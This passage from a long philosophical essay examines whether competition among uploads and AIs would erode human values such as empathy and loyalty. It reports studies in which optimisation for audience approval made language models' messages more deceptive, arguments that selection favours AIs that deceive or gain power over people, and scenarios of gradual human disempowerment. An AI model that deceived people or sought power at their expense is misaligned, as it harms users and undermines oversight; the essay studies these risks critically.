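A bad record does not deter a cheat who can leave it behind, and a copied mind may be able to take a new name freely. Suppose again that whoever helps loses 1 and whoever receives help gains 3, so that two honest partners each gain 2 per meeting. A cheat who takes a new name each time gains 3 per meeting, because every partner mistakes it for an honest stranger. The others can protect themselves by making each newcomer help once before it receives anything. The cheat then loses 1 and gains 3 under each name, an average of 1 per meeting, so it does worse than an honest partner in the long run. But honest newcomers also have to help before they receive anything. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described this general distrust in 2001 as the social cost of cheap pseudonyms.

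Honesty is hardest to sustain among copies with short lives. If a copy will have only two meetings before its owner deletes it, honesty brings it a payoff of 1 and cheating brings it 2. This could be the usual case if most working copies live as briefly as Hanson expects. One solution is for all copies in a lineage to share a reputation. If clients avoid every copy of a lawyer after one of them cheats, her lineage has a strong reason to produce honest copies. Reputation then outlasts the individual copy, but honest copies also lose clients when another copy cheats.

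Large gaps in power are harder to fix. Hall acknowledges that AIs may differ in ability far more than people do, and that an early lead may bring resources that widen it. That could remove the advantage of returning favours. Millidge replies that an agent can be much more powerful than any other and still be weaker than all the others combined, so a coalition can restrain it. Boehm's foragers relied on the same logic, which works only if the weaker parties can combine in time.

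Hall reassures people who fall behind by citing the economic law of comparative advantage. In his example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four of the more complicated doohickeys in an hour, while her neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day she makes 64 widgets and he makes eight doohickeys, and she trades him 12 widgets for all eight. The trade saves her half an hour and him four hours, so both gain even though she is faster at making both products.

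The example leaves out copying. Trading with Joe saves her half an hour, which is worth four widgets to her. If she could run a copy of herself in Joe's workshop, the copy would make 64 widgets a day, and she would gain more than she does by trading if its upkeep took fewer than 60 of them. Comparative advantage shows only that trading with Joe is better for her than ignoring him, not that it is better than replacing him, so Joe depends on the law that protects his workshop.

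### Cooperating because it pays

Suppose the woman with the stew learns that her friend is about to move abroad and will never repay her. She has a reason to stop feeding him if she does it because she expects favours in return, but not if she does it because she is fond of him. Most of the arguments so far concern the first motive, and a commenter on Millidge's transcript objects that this motive has little to do with friendship. Two AIs that cooperate only while it benefits them will turn on each other when it no longer does.

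Millidge gives a partial answer. Working out the best moment to betray someone takes a lot of thought, so people rely on simple rules such as "do not steal", and he thinks values are rules of this kind. The commenter replies that people drop useful habits very easily. A child who learns to ask its parents for lifts stops asking when it can drive, and a clever AI could drop honesty in the same way as soon as it noticed an exception. Millidge accepts that AIs with enough computing power might calculate every case and have no values in the philosopher's sense, although their calculations might always favour cooperating.

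Selection could still favour real attachment if partners can detect it, as Frank argued about human emotions. The argument seems stronger for AIs whose partners can read their code. A partner could see that an AI would betray it for a large enough gain and go elsewhere, so the AI does better if it would keep its word even when betrayal would benefit it. But a fixed rule would satisfy the partner just as well as affection. Hall makes a similar point about strong emotions such as the thirst for revenge, which deters attackers by making retaliation certain. AIs that can guarantee their behaviour in other ways could do without it. His list of the traits an AI would keep while it repeatedly improved itself includes intelligence, a knowledge of economics and game theory, trustworthiness and self-interest, but not affection.

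The same technology can therefore support cooperation while removing a reason for people to have a cooperative disposition. Millidge similarly thinks perfect monitoring would make many human values disappear, "although maybe this is good".

Affection is more likely to persist in uploads than to arise in AIs designed from scratch, because uploads already have it. If affection makes them reliable partners, there is no selection pressure to replace it unless another guarantee of reliability takes fewer resources. Animals still have many traits from hundreds of millions of years ago, despite constant competition, because evolution builds on existing traits. An AI that has never felt affection would have no reason to acquire it if a rule produced the same conduct.

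Cooperation can also exclude outsiders. Another commenter accepts that machines might show trust, reputation and something like play, but sees no reason to think that their coalitions would include people, or any machine with experiences. Corporations keep agreements and protect their reputations, but a world of only corporations would be lifeless. A further comment notes that people cooperate well with one another yet have treated other animals badly. Millidge hopes that a growing coalition of minds would need values that newcomers could accept, so one that cared only about paperclips would attract nobody. But such a coalition could offer a mind that loves staples a merger into a new mind that cares 99 per cent about paperclips and one per cent about staples. The newcomer may well accept if it would otherwise get no staples.

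### Competing now and caring later

A patient agent might avoid this problem by doing whatever wins during the competition, accumulating resources, and using them for what it values once the competition has ended. Selection would then act on strategies but not on the values behind them, because patient agents with kind or cruel values would behave the same way until the competition ended, even if it lasted a thousand years.

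The plan works only if the mind can ensure that its later versions still want what it wants now. Checking that takes time and requires rejecting improvements whose effects are hard to predict. A rival that is happy to have powerful successors, whatever they want, can skip the checks. It can redesign itself sooner and send copies to places where it can never supervise them. Colonies that broke away are a rough parallel, since the mother country lost control of them but its language and laws still spread across a continent.

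Selection would therefore work against minds that insist on passing on their values exactly, and also against very careless ones, because a mind whose successors have nothing in common with it hasn't spread. The most successful minds would probably fall in between. How strict they are would depend on how hard it is to verify a successor's values, which nobody knows yet. Today's values would be hard to hand down unchanged, but so would the goal of a fanatical paperclip maker.

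### Play, art and costly display

One evolutionary explanation for why people dance, write poetry and give expensive parties is that these activities signal their qualities to others. A peacock's tail works similarly. Only a healthy bird can carry the burden, so the tail is a signal of health that weaker birds can't fake. If digital minds also need to prove their qualities, they might keep art and play for that purpose. Bostrom considers this hope but gives three reasons to doubt it.

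Uploads would reproduce by copying, but that is only a weak reason to expect them to stop displaying. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but people also display to impress allies and rivals. Bostrom quotes an anthropologist who counts the Moon landings as a prestige contest between nations.

His strongest reason is that better ways of proving things may replace display. A bank considering a loan looks at statements and ownership papers and pays little attention to the applicant's watch. Digital minds could let an auditor inspect them directly, which would be just as hard to fake as display and use far fewer resources. It is easy to see how this would work for wealth or skill at arithmetic, but it would work less well for originality, since an auditor might have to see a poem to know that a mind can write one. Even then, a single test would be enough. Inspection also can't replace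 display where the aim is to outdo somebody, because status then depends on spending more than a rival.

Bostrom adds that some displays aren't worth keeping. At potlatch ceremonies on the north-west coast of America, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying great quantities of their own wealth. Future minds might signal in ways that give no more pleasure than a potlatch did. He is right that display could survive but that we can't count on it.

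Display could also support sharing, a possibility Bostrom doesn't pursue. A lavish gift shows that the giver has plenty to spare, and unlike burning blankets for show, it helps someone else. But the giver has to gain more than it gives away, and a mind that earns barely enough to keep running has very little to spare for display.

Millidge treats play and curiosity as drives that make a learner try new things, which any learner has to do. But a mind that understood this could schedule its experiments without enjoying them, just as a company runs a research department. So exploration seems likely to survive competition, but the enjoyment of it seems much less likely to.

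### What slack does

Slack means the resources left over after survival needs are met. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes slack as one of the few things that stop competition from eliminating every other value. Millidge disagrees. He thinks slack mostly produces drift, the random decay that relaxed selection allows, and he attributes all the cooperative values on his list to competition rather than slack.

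The two views concern different stages. Competition may have been necessary to build sympathy, and people may still need slack to extend it to famine victims who can never repay them. Millidge's argument about drift also fits genes better than software. An upload can check each copy against the original, so its values would drift only through learning or editing, and it has some control over both.

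Even cooperation that eventually benefits the helper requires some reserves, because whoever helps first is worse off until the favour is returned. A copy whose reserves are smaller than the cost of helping goes bankrupt before it is repaid, even if repayment is certain. Lenders could cover the gap, but they would have to know which copies keep their word. Competition that keeps copies close to subsistence therefore threatens mutually beneficial cooperation as well as generosity.

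Neither slack nor competition guarantees anything good, as one of Millidge's commenters argues. A reply concedes this and defends only the claim that competition can produce goodness and did so in humans. That is enough to refute premise 4 as a general law, but we can infer little from it about how likely another good outcome is.

### Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers can now run selection experiments on language models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 agents in a market where they earned money by answering sums with five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy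 of a successful agent's. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, that they wrote.

After 25 rounds, the share of correct answers had risen from 37 to 94 per cent in the market where mistakes were expensive. In the market where text was expensive, it had fallen from 37 to 10 per cent, and the agents wrote about half as much as before. Accuracy fell there, even though nothing penalised it, because agents need to write out their working to get such sums right, and each line of working cost them money. The selection was harsh, since an agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

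The agents never learned the payment rules and had no memory, so none of them chose to become careless. A third version, with random removals and no money, ended at 67 per cent. That change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may lead to instructions that produce slightly better answers. The experiment supports a careful form of premise 4, in which selection removes a trait that nobody pays for if it uses up something scarce. It also suggests that empathy might survive in a market that pays for some other skill, if empathy is as closely tied to that skill as accuracy is to written working.

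Reputation can make generosity advantageous, at least in some populations. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives away part of its resources and the recipient receives twice that amount. No agent met the same partner twice, but each donor could see how generous the recipient had been the last time, and how generous that recipient's partner had been before that. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This went on for ten generations.

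Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, those built on GPT-4o became less so, and those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Five runs can't establish a threshold, but the pattern is consistent with the tit-for-tat calculation. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, Claude's populations did better still and punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, while Gemini's punished in 14 per cent and became much poorer.

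These models are now old, and Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that new Claude agents tended to write more generous strategies than their predecessors. The agents also knew the rules and that the richer half would survive, so the experiment mixes selection with planning.

Competition for an audience had a more troubling result. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers chose between two versions of each message, and the training reinforced the version most of them preferred. The models had instructions to stay truthful. A larger model then checked the messages for harmful content.

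Training increased the harm in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. One model's rate of false information in social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, while the other's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, the one exception. Several of the increases were small in absolute terms. Misleading sales pitches from one model rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent at most, which is reported in the abstract as a 14 per cent rise. That rise appears there beside a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the paper's tables show that the two came from different training methods. The trained model was still persuasive to real people, who preferred its pitches in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

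The simulated customers saw only the pitch, so a false claim that a watch case was made of silicone carried no penalty. If customers could have reliably checked such claims, the same competition might have rewarded honesty, which is why Hall's guarantees matter so much to his argument.

An AI's current behavior doesn't reliably predict how selection would shape it. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared existing language models with a mathematical model of an evolving population. As the stakes rose, the language models cooperated more, whereas defection became more dominant in the evolving population. The paper presents these results as descriptions of two different things, not as a test of one against the other. Language models learned from human writing, which is full of advice about fairness, so they start with habits they didn't evolve. Populations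 of them show how quickly incentives can change behavior, but not whether a mind that hadn't learned from human writing would develop similar habits, or whether any of these agents cares about another.

### Whether selection would favour AIs over people

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that selection will act on AI systems because they vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and some spread more widely than others. He expected companies and armies under pressure from their rivals to choose systems that get results, even if those systems deceive people or gain power over them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the AI intends. An AI that helps engineers build cleverer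 AIs that are harder to understand would count as selfish, even if everyone involved means well.

Hendrycks also asks whether the usual sources of altruism would protect people. Reciprocity works while people have something to offer in return. Kinship would lead AIs to favour similar AIs. AIs could therefore cooperate well with one another while people lost out.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that selection by people differs from blind natural selection. They argue that customers who want obedient AI will buy it, much as breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the friendly ones. They accept that selfishness could evolve if AIs escaped human control and competed on their own. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) aims to simulate selection through customers, with users who do badly tending to copy the choices of those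 who do better.

The comparison with dogs works best for traits buyers can see. A farmer notices when a dog bites. The customers in El and Zou's experiment chose the trained models without knowing that the models' pitches contained more false claims, and nobody in the token market asked for wrong answers. Buyers can domesticate AI only as far as they can observe it. They may also want something that harms others, such as an agent that bargains ruthlessly for them.

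People could lose influence even if every AI did what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can do well while responding less to what people want. This requires no sudden breakthrough or hostile machine. The argument extends premise 4 from individual dispositions to institutions. Tomasello traces human concern for partners to mutual dependence, which would weaken between people and the organisations that run their world.

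*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) replies that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines. People who see their position getting worse may well interrupt that progress. They can vote, strike, tax the owners of AI or keep a share of the ownership themselves. Kulveit and colleagues agree that the outcome can be avoided, but think this will take international coordination and extensive regulation. People will find it easier to secure their share while governments still depend on taxes from wages, because that dependence gives governments a strong reason to listen to wage earners.

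## Whether a change of values is a loss

Premise 5 is that the change would be a loss. Showing that values would change isn't enough to establish this. People 50,000 years ago probably cared about things that we don't, and hardly anyone today regrets the change. Whether a future change would be bad depends on what replaces sharing, empathy and loyalty, and people who disagree about premise 5 often have different replacements in mind.

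### Four outcomes

Suppose the woman with the stew uploads her mind, and after many rounds of copying and editing, none of her successors would recognise her feeling for her friend. They might no longer be conscious, like the modules in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. They might be conscious but have no joy or attachments, as in his scenario of endless work. They might lead rich lives and care deeply about things we would find strange. Or their values might be better than hers by her own standards, for instance if they felt for every stranger what she felt for her friend.

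It is easiest to show that Bostrom's two scenarios are bad. If nobody is conscious, nothing goes well for anyone, so the world has no value unless things like knowledge and beauty matter even if nobody enjoys them. If the workers are conscious but joyless, their lives may be bad for them, and a world full of misery would be worse than an empty one. Someone who thinks it matters how lives go for those who live them can accept both judgments without thinking that human values are special.

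A change of values is much less objectionable if it improves them by our own standards. In an essay on transhumanist values, Bostrom describes human nature as unfinished work that people may learn to improve, so he does not object to change in itself.

Lives that are rich but very unlike ours are the hardest case. The forum post *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* defends the view that experiences matter only so far as they resemble human ones. The writer points out that a being can get what it wants without anything good happening. A paperclip-making machine achieves its goal, but so, in a sense, does an electrical switch flipped to a position labelled "pleasure". Requiring similarity to humans at least rules out the switch, but the writer reluctantly admits that it would also make people in distant cultures count for slightly less than compatriots.

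In reply, a commenter imagined a species that has never had love, friendship or humour. If somebody invented one of these, the species would apply the same rule and dismiss it as worthless, which the commenter thinks would be a mistake. The writer answered that nobody could show it was a mistake, and that a world in which humour had no value would be acceptable.

The reply makes it hard to believe that value stops where human experience stops. But the commenter accepts that resemblance to humans is still useful evidence that a being is conscious. An observer today might not be able to tell a strange and wonderful civilisation from one in which nobody feels anything, since both would be busy and very capable. This is a reason to be cautious about creating strange minds, even for someone who would be delighted if they were happy.

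### Fitness and descendants

Bostrom holds that being fitter does not make something better, and gives a plague as his example. A germ that multiplies at our expense is fitter than we are in those circumstances, but nobody concludes that a world full of germs would be an improvement. His point removes one reason people might have for welcoming the successors' values, namely that they won the competition, but it does not show that those values are bad.

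Hanson is readier to accept the winners, though he doesn't claim that they are better. In *On Evolved Values* he argues that selection favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans do this through a jumble of habits and desires that they poorly understand. A creature that knew directly that it wanted descendants could work out how to get them in many different environments, so Hanson expects enough further selection to make our descendants, biological or artificial, into such creatures. If a government rewarded kindness with permission to reproduce, these descendants would be kind in order to get it.

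Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, though he has long been used to the idea that distant descendants will be weird. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl, which would take a strong government over the whole civilisation. He fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot while it kept its old values, and he doesn't think the escape is worth it. One can therefore agree with Hanson that evolution shouldn't be halted and still think that the change of values is a loss.

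Hanson also has an argument for people who care about helping others. Someone who builds a useful bridge instead of having descendants helps civilisation now but leaves fewer people inclined to build bridges later, and he questions whether civilisation is better off as a result. This is a good reason for generous people to spread generosity, but a poor reason to replace it with a wish for descendants, because whether they kept building bridges would then depend on whether it helped them have descendants.

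In a later addition to the post, Hanson accepts that there may be stable arrangements in which maximising reproduction also serves some other set of values. But he doubts that people could maintain the right conditions for long, and thinks the arrangement might drift towards supporting different values.

Others are more optimistic and argue that evolution produced everything we now value, so we can trust it to produce more. But evolution also produced parasites and famine, so its record doesn't support general trust. These optimists also argue that people are part of evolution and can't stand outside it. If so, people's attempts to steer evolution are part of it too, and the argument gives no reason to leave selection alone.

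How precisely people can measure something has little to do with how much it matters. People who hold a related view judge the future by its technology or complexity, because these are easier to define than happiness. But the smoothness of the universe is even easier to define, and nobody wants to maximise it. A complex world could also belong to any of the four outcomes.

### Keeping what exists

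Even an improvement might destroy something worth keeping. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. His two main reasons were that we can value something as the particular thing it is and because of its relation to us.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the first reason with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had made it from a unique material, and could have destroyed it to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, if he had done so, he would have treated *David* as a mere container for beauty. They illustrate the second reason with a bride who keeps her wedding dress even though she could buy a finer one.

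Cohen applied this to human nature. He wouldn't want genetic engineering to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, partly because they help make us the creatures we cherish. Unusually, his view implies that a change could be a loss even if it improved our values by our own standards. The accidental origin of human nature also doesn't undermine his argument. If our ancestors had evolved differently, the same argument would have supported keeping that other nature, simply because it existed.

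The bias toward existing things can be outweighed. Suppose we could measure value, and an existing thing were worth 100 and the bias added 20 (the numbers are not Cohen's). We would then refuse a replacement worth 110 but accept one worth 130, though with some regret. Cohen also held that justice always outweighs the bias, which is a large exception for a philosopher who spent much of his career arguing for equality.

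Pugh and colleagues see a difficulty in applying the argument about statues to human nature. Particular people exist, but it is unclear whether "humanity" exists in the same sense, and future people don't exist yet. The argument may therefore give a reason not to alter existing people, but no reason to make our successors resemble us. One reply is that humans as a group can value the nature that their shared history gave them.

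Cohen also distinguished between a thing remaining what it is and remaining exactly as it is. His example was All Souls College in Oxford, which Pugh and colleagues note got plumbing and electricity without losing its identity. A glass tower in the middle of its main quad would change that identity. By analogy, sympathy that gradually reaches more people could still be sympathy, whereas a calculation that produces the same gifts would replace it.

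Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises a problem for Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist now. Suppose All Souls College becomes a Christian rock label and its fellows could immediately change it back. Anyone who loved the college would want them to, but Cohen's principle gives the fellows a reason to preserve the record label, because it is the valuable thing that exists now. Applied to values, the principle gives people today a reason to prevent a world of strange successors, but once that world existed, the principle would give its inhabitants a reason to keep it.

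Nebel also doubts that respect for valuable things always requires keeping them. A sandcastle can be valuable for its own sake, yet we have no reason to preserve it for as long as possible. He discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's alternative, that we have reason to preserve the valuable things we actually value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, similarly starts from the fact that people become attached to things and that breaking an attachment is painful. These accounts explain why the woman would grieve at the thought of losing her sympathy. They are less useful for thinking about successors who never had it, or about an edit that removes both the attachment and the pain of losing it.

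Nebel's own proposal limits the reason for preservation to valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly. It would protect the woman herself, since her life can go well. Nothing can go well or badly for her sympathy, so it would need protection only if she or somebody else were worse off without it. This seems a sounder basis for premise 5 than the mere fact that human nature exists.

### One generation choosing for the rest

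People who fear a change in values may want to choose the values of everyone who comes after them. The writer C. S. Lewis warned against this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation that could decide what its descendants would want. A few hundred planners, whom he called conditioners, would in effect rule billions of people not yet born. Later generations might have wonderful machines but would still be weaker, because the planners would have determined how they used those machines.

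Parents have always shaped their children's values. Lewis thought they could do so without tyranny because they were subject to the moral law they taught. He called this law the Tao and believed that cultures everywhere had recognised it. In his example, a Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country passes on what he takes to be the truth. A father who teaches this only because the belief is useful treats his son as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. The conditioners would be like the second father, since they would see conscience as something to manufacture.

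The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this warning in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He takes it seriously because people who learn to shape the values of AI could end up in a position like the conditioners'. But he thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Suppose you can create either Alice, who would care only about paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and be glad to exist. Creating Bob overrides no one's existing values, so it is very different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain against her will while she sleeps.

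Lewis might answer that Bob is still a slave, because somebody else decided what he would want. Carlsmith replies that Bob reasons and chooses as freely as he would if he had the same character by accident. If you learned that a powerful being had created you to pursue your present goals, you would be no less able to quit your job. Every character has causes, and on this account you are no less free when one of those causes is somebody's intention.

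Carlsmith doesn't think this makes every choice of successors acceptable. He gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Nobody brainwashes the copies, and they may be glad to exist, yet the dictator still seems to tyrannise the future. One explanation is that he denies anyone with another outlook a share in it.

When someone tries to change the values of people who already exist, it matters whether those people consent, understand what may happen and can refuse. The method also matters. Carlsmith welcomes thought experiments that might change his moral views, but he wouldn't let anybody adjust his neurons to change them. Young children are a harder case because they have no settled values for a parent to consult. Someone who teaches a child to share can't first find out whether the child is a committed egoist. Carlsmith concludes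 that some shaping of values is unavoidable and need not be oppressive.

Leaving everything to selection isn't a neutral alternative. Carlsmith points out that unguided nature produced smallpox and parasitic wasps as well as human love, and he sees no reason in principle to prefer its influence. But he wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice.

Lewis's warning applies more strongly to some of the four outcomes than to others. If one generation permanently fixed its exact values, it would prevent later people from developing strange but rich values or from improving on ours. A generation that ruled out only misery and the end of consciousness would leave its successors free to decide nearly everything else.

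### Whether a primate origin undermines the values

Some philosophers think we should trust our values less if they evolved because they were advantageous, as premise 1 claims. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Philosophers who make evolutionary debunking arguments think natural selection shaped our values in a similar way, regardless of whether they are true.

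Sharon Street gave the best-known version in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argued against moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If selection had nothing to do with these truths, it would have led us to them only by an astonishing coincidence. Realists could answer that grasping the truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But a simpler explanation is that ancestors who felt they had to feed their children raised more of them, whether or not the feeling matched a moral truth.

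David Enoch replies that survival is usually good. Selection leads creatures to value what helps them survive, so it would lead them roughly towards moral truth even if they couldn't detect it. Critics answer that the claim that survival is good is itself a value judgment of the kind in dispute. Another reply is that Street's reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs, perhaps including those about mathematics. The mathematical case depends on whether a false belief about numbers would have harmed our ancestors more than a false belief about duty. That seems likely for simple sums and much less likely for advanced mathematics.

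Other philosophers accept debunking arguments against only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism but not impartial concern for everyone, because selection doesn't readily explain such concern. If they are right, a change that weakened favouritism and strengthened concern for strangers could bring us closer to the moral truth.

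Street rejected realism and defended constructivism, the view that moral truths depend on the attitudes of those who do the valuing. The history of etiquette doesn't cast doubt on table manners, because the rules of etiquette are only what people have settled on. A constructivist can likewise keep her primate values and fight to preserve them. But she can't assume that successors with entirely different attitudes would be making a mistake. For her, premise 5 is a judgment based on our own attitudes, and those successors might judge differently.

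Dale and Saad think that constructivism only partly protects moral beliefs from evolutionary facts that count against them. Someone might believe that wasting food is always wrong, then drop the belief after learning how it evolved and thinking it over. If moral truth depends on which beliefs survive such reflection, the evolutionary facts would count against this one even for a constructivist.

Debunking arguments give little reason to welcome the loss of human values. Selection would have shaped the successors' values too, perhaps more directly than ours, which people have spent centuries arguing about and revising. The arguments also apply mainly to beliefs and ideals. The woman may have to defend her belief that people ought to help their friends, but she needs no evidence for her fondness for her friend, because it isn't a belief.

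Dale and Saad are mainly interested in how AI systems might respond to such arguments. A system that never encountered them in training might change its values when it later did. Training it to accept only the good ones would be difficult. An AI might correctly learn to reject prejudice against other species because it arose from tribalism, and then also reject the importance of friends and family, which has similar roots. Loyalty could then disappear through a bad generalisation, without any competition.

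### Lost clans and loyal copies

Suppose a society has gained equality by losing clan loyalty. Its courts once favoured people with many relatives, and orphans without relatives got nothing. Now the law treats everyone alike and the state supports orphans. However, an old man whose grandfather could call on eighty relatives has a pension but only two visitors a year.

Cohen's view fits this case well. The clan was valuable to its members, so they have reason to regret its end, but justice for the orphans outweighs that reason. A strict follower of de Lazari-Radek and Singer might see nothing to regret in the loss of favouritism itself. But the old man has still lost company and protection, and his loneliness is bad for him wherever his feelings came from.

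People tend to approve of whichever values won, so the fact that modern egalitarians would call the change an improvement is limited evidence that it was one. Stronger evidence would be that members of the old clans had changed their minds for reasons they could already understand, such as sympathy for the orphans next door. If a king had broken up the clans to weaken his rivals, the result might be just as fair, but clan members could still object to his methods.

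A lineage of copies with perfect loyalty and no empathy is a harder case for anyone who judges only by contentment. Suppose a million copies are all conscious and happy in their work. Each would delete itself for the good of the lineage, but none minds when another is in pain. The others repair an injured copy if that takes fewer resources than replacing it. If ignoring it takes the fewest, they leave it running in pain.

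Someone who counts only total happiness could approve of this lineage as long as injuries were rare. On Bostrom's view, the lineage would have no more worth even if it filled the world. The copies' loyalty can't make up for their lack of empathy, because they are loyal to the lineage, which gives the injured copy no claim on anyone. Outsiders would be even worse off, since their treatment would depend entirely on whether they were useful or dangerous.

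How the lineage began also matters. If an employer made the first copy by deleting the sympathy of a woman who would have refused the change, the employer wronged her, even if her successors are cheerful. If engineers built the first copy without sympathy, they overrode nobody's values, as in Bob's case. The main objection would then be to what happens to the injured copies and to outsiders.

The former clan members lost an attachment but kept their concern for people who suffer. If their new institutions neglected lonely old men, someone could point this out and others would have a reason to care. The copies would understand the same complaint, but it would give them no motive to change anything unless the neglect harmed the lineage.

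## Superorganisms as communities that keep trust

Superorganisms, such as lineages of copies that would each accept deletion for the good of the rest, are one of the two remedies in premise 6 for the loss of human values. They look promising because their members could trust one another however fierce the competition outside became. But members of a group can trust one another without being very kind, so a lot depends on how a superorganism gets its members to cooperate.

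### Superorganisms in biology

A honeybee worker that stings a bear dies and leaves no offspring. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) explains that selection acts on whole colonies as well as on single bees. Colonies differ, produce new colonies, and the new ones resemble the old because they come from the same queen's line. A colony with brave workers can therefore leave more colonies than its neighbours, even though those workers leave no offspring.

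Selection also acts within a group, often in the opposite direction to selection between groups. Most cells in a body stop dividing when the body has enough of them. A cell with a mutation that removes this limit leaves more descendants than the cells around it, and the tumour its descendants form may kill the body.

Rainey reports an experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of two bacterial strains, identical except that one glowed green and the other red. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and used samples from the other half to start 60 new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green cells, which grew faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, the red cells survived. Selection between groups protected a type that loses within each group,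 which is how group selection is supposed to favour loyalty.

*Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms* (Kesebir, 2019) lists five properties of a superorganism. Its members communicate, act as one, have few inherited differences, share a common fate and have ways of settling conflicts in the group's favour. Members gain little by cheating because they are similar and share a fate, and policing deals with those who still try.

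Human groups have all five properties to some degree. People lack the close kinship of bees because they marry into other groups, but a shared culture makes them behave alike, and they conform most to people they identify with. In one study that Kesebir cites, psychology students went along with other psychology students' judgments 58 per cent of the time, but with ancient history students' judgments only 8 per cent of the time. Danger strengthens such bonds, as when George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 90 per cent in the month of the September 11 attacks. The bonds loosen again in times of peace and plenty.

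Some researchers think that human groups became superorganisms long ago. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a 2023 journal issue, describes a model in which a closed group of people and its culture formed a kind of organism more than half a million years ago. But Rainey thinks people are highly unlikely ever to live like bees or termites. The main obstacle is probably that members of a human group have their own children, so what is best for one person's descendants may be bad for another's. This obstacle would largely disappear among copies of a single mind.

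### Shulman's argument

Shulman begins with the fact that people work much better at some times than at others. Suppose an upload works eight hours a day at 60 per cent of her best on average, which is equivalent to 4.8 hours of her best work. Now suppose her employer saves her state when she is rested and absorbed in the job, starts a fresh copy from it for every short task, and deletes each copy when the task is done. The same computer then produces 24 hours of her best work a day, five times as much. (These figures are only an illustration, but Shulman too expects a several-fold gain on tasks that take less than about an hour.) For a longer job, her employer could have one copy learn what the job requires, save that copy's state, and start the short-lived copies from it.

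Deletion also lets a lineage experiment on minds. It could put a million copies through different courses of training, start the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. It could try the equivalent of drugs or brain surgery in the same way, although most such changes would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill.

All this requires copies that don't mind deletion, since an upload who sees it as death will try to escape. Shulman thinks enough people would accept it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as shared memories and intentions, rather than being the same individual. For someone who agrees, being replaced by a copy made last night is like forgetting an evening after drinking too much. In a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, more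 than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Shulman concedes that these cases involve a person's own successor, whereas a deleted copy often leaves only siblings, made from the same original. But people also die for causes, and a soldier willing to die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her plans.

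Even an upload who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make her copies care about each other. Suppose she is about to become two copies and cares equally about both. She wants each copy to give up an hour of computer time if that would save three hours for the other, but a copy that cares only about itself will refuse. She can avoid this by changing her own attitudes before the copying, so that both copies start out devoted to each other.

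Engineers could establish trust by putting copies of one saved state through staged temptations and monitoring their software as they respond. No copy would remember earlier trials, so the testers could repeat a trap as often as they liked, and the results would apply to every later copy started from that state. Experience might still change a copy's loyalties after it started work. To prevent this value drift, the lineage would delete each copy after a limited time and start a new one from the tested state.

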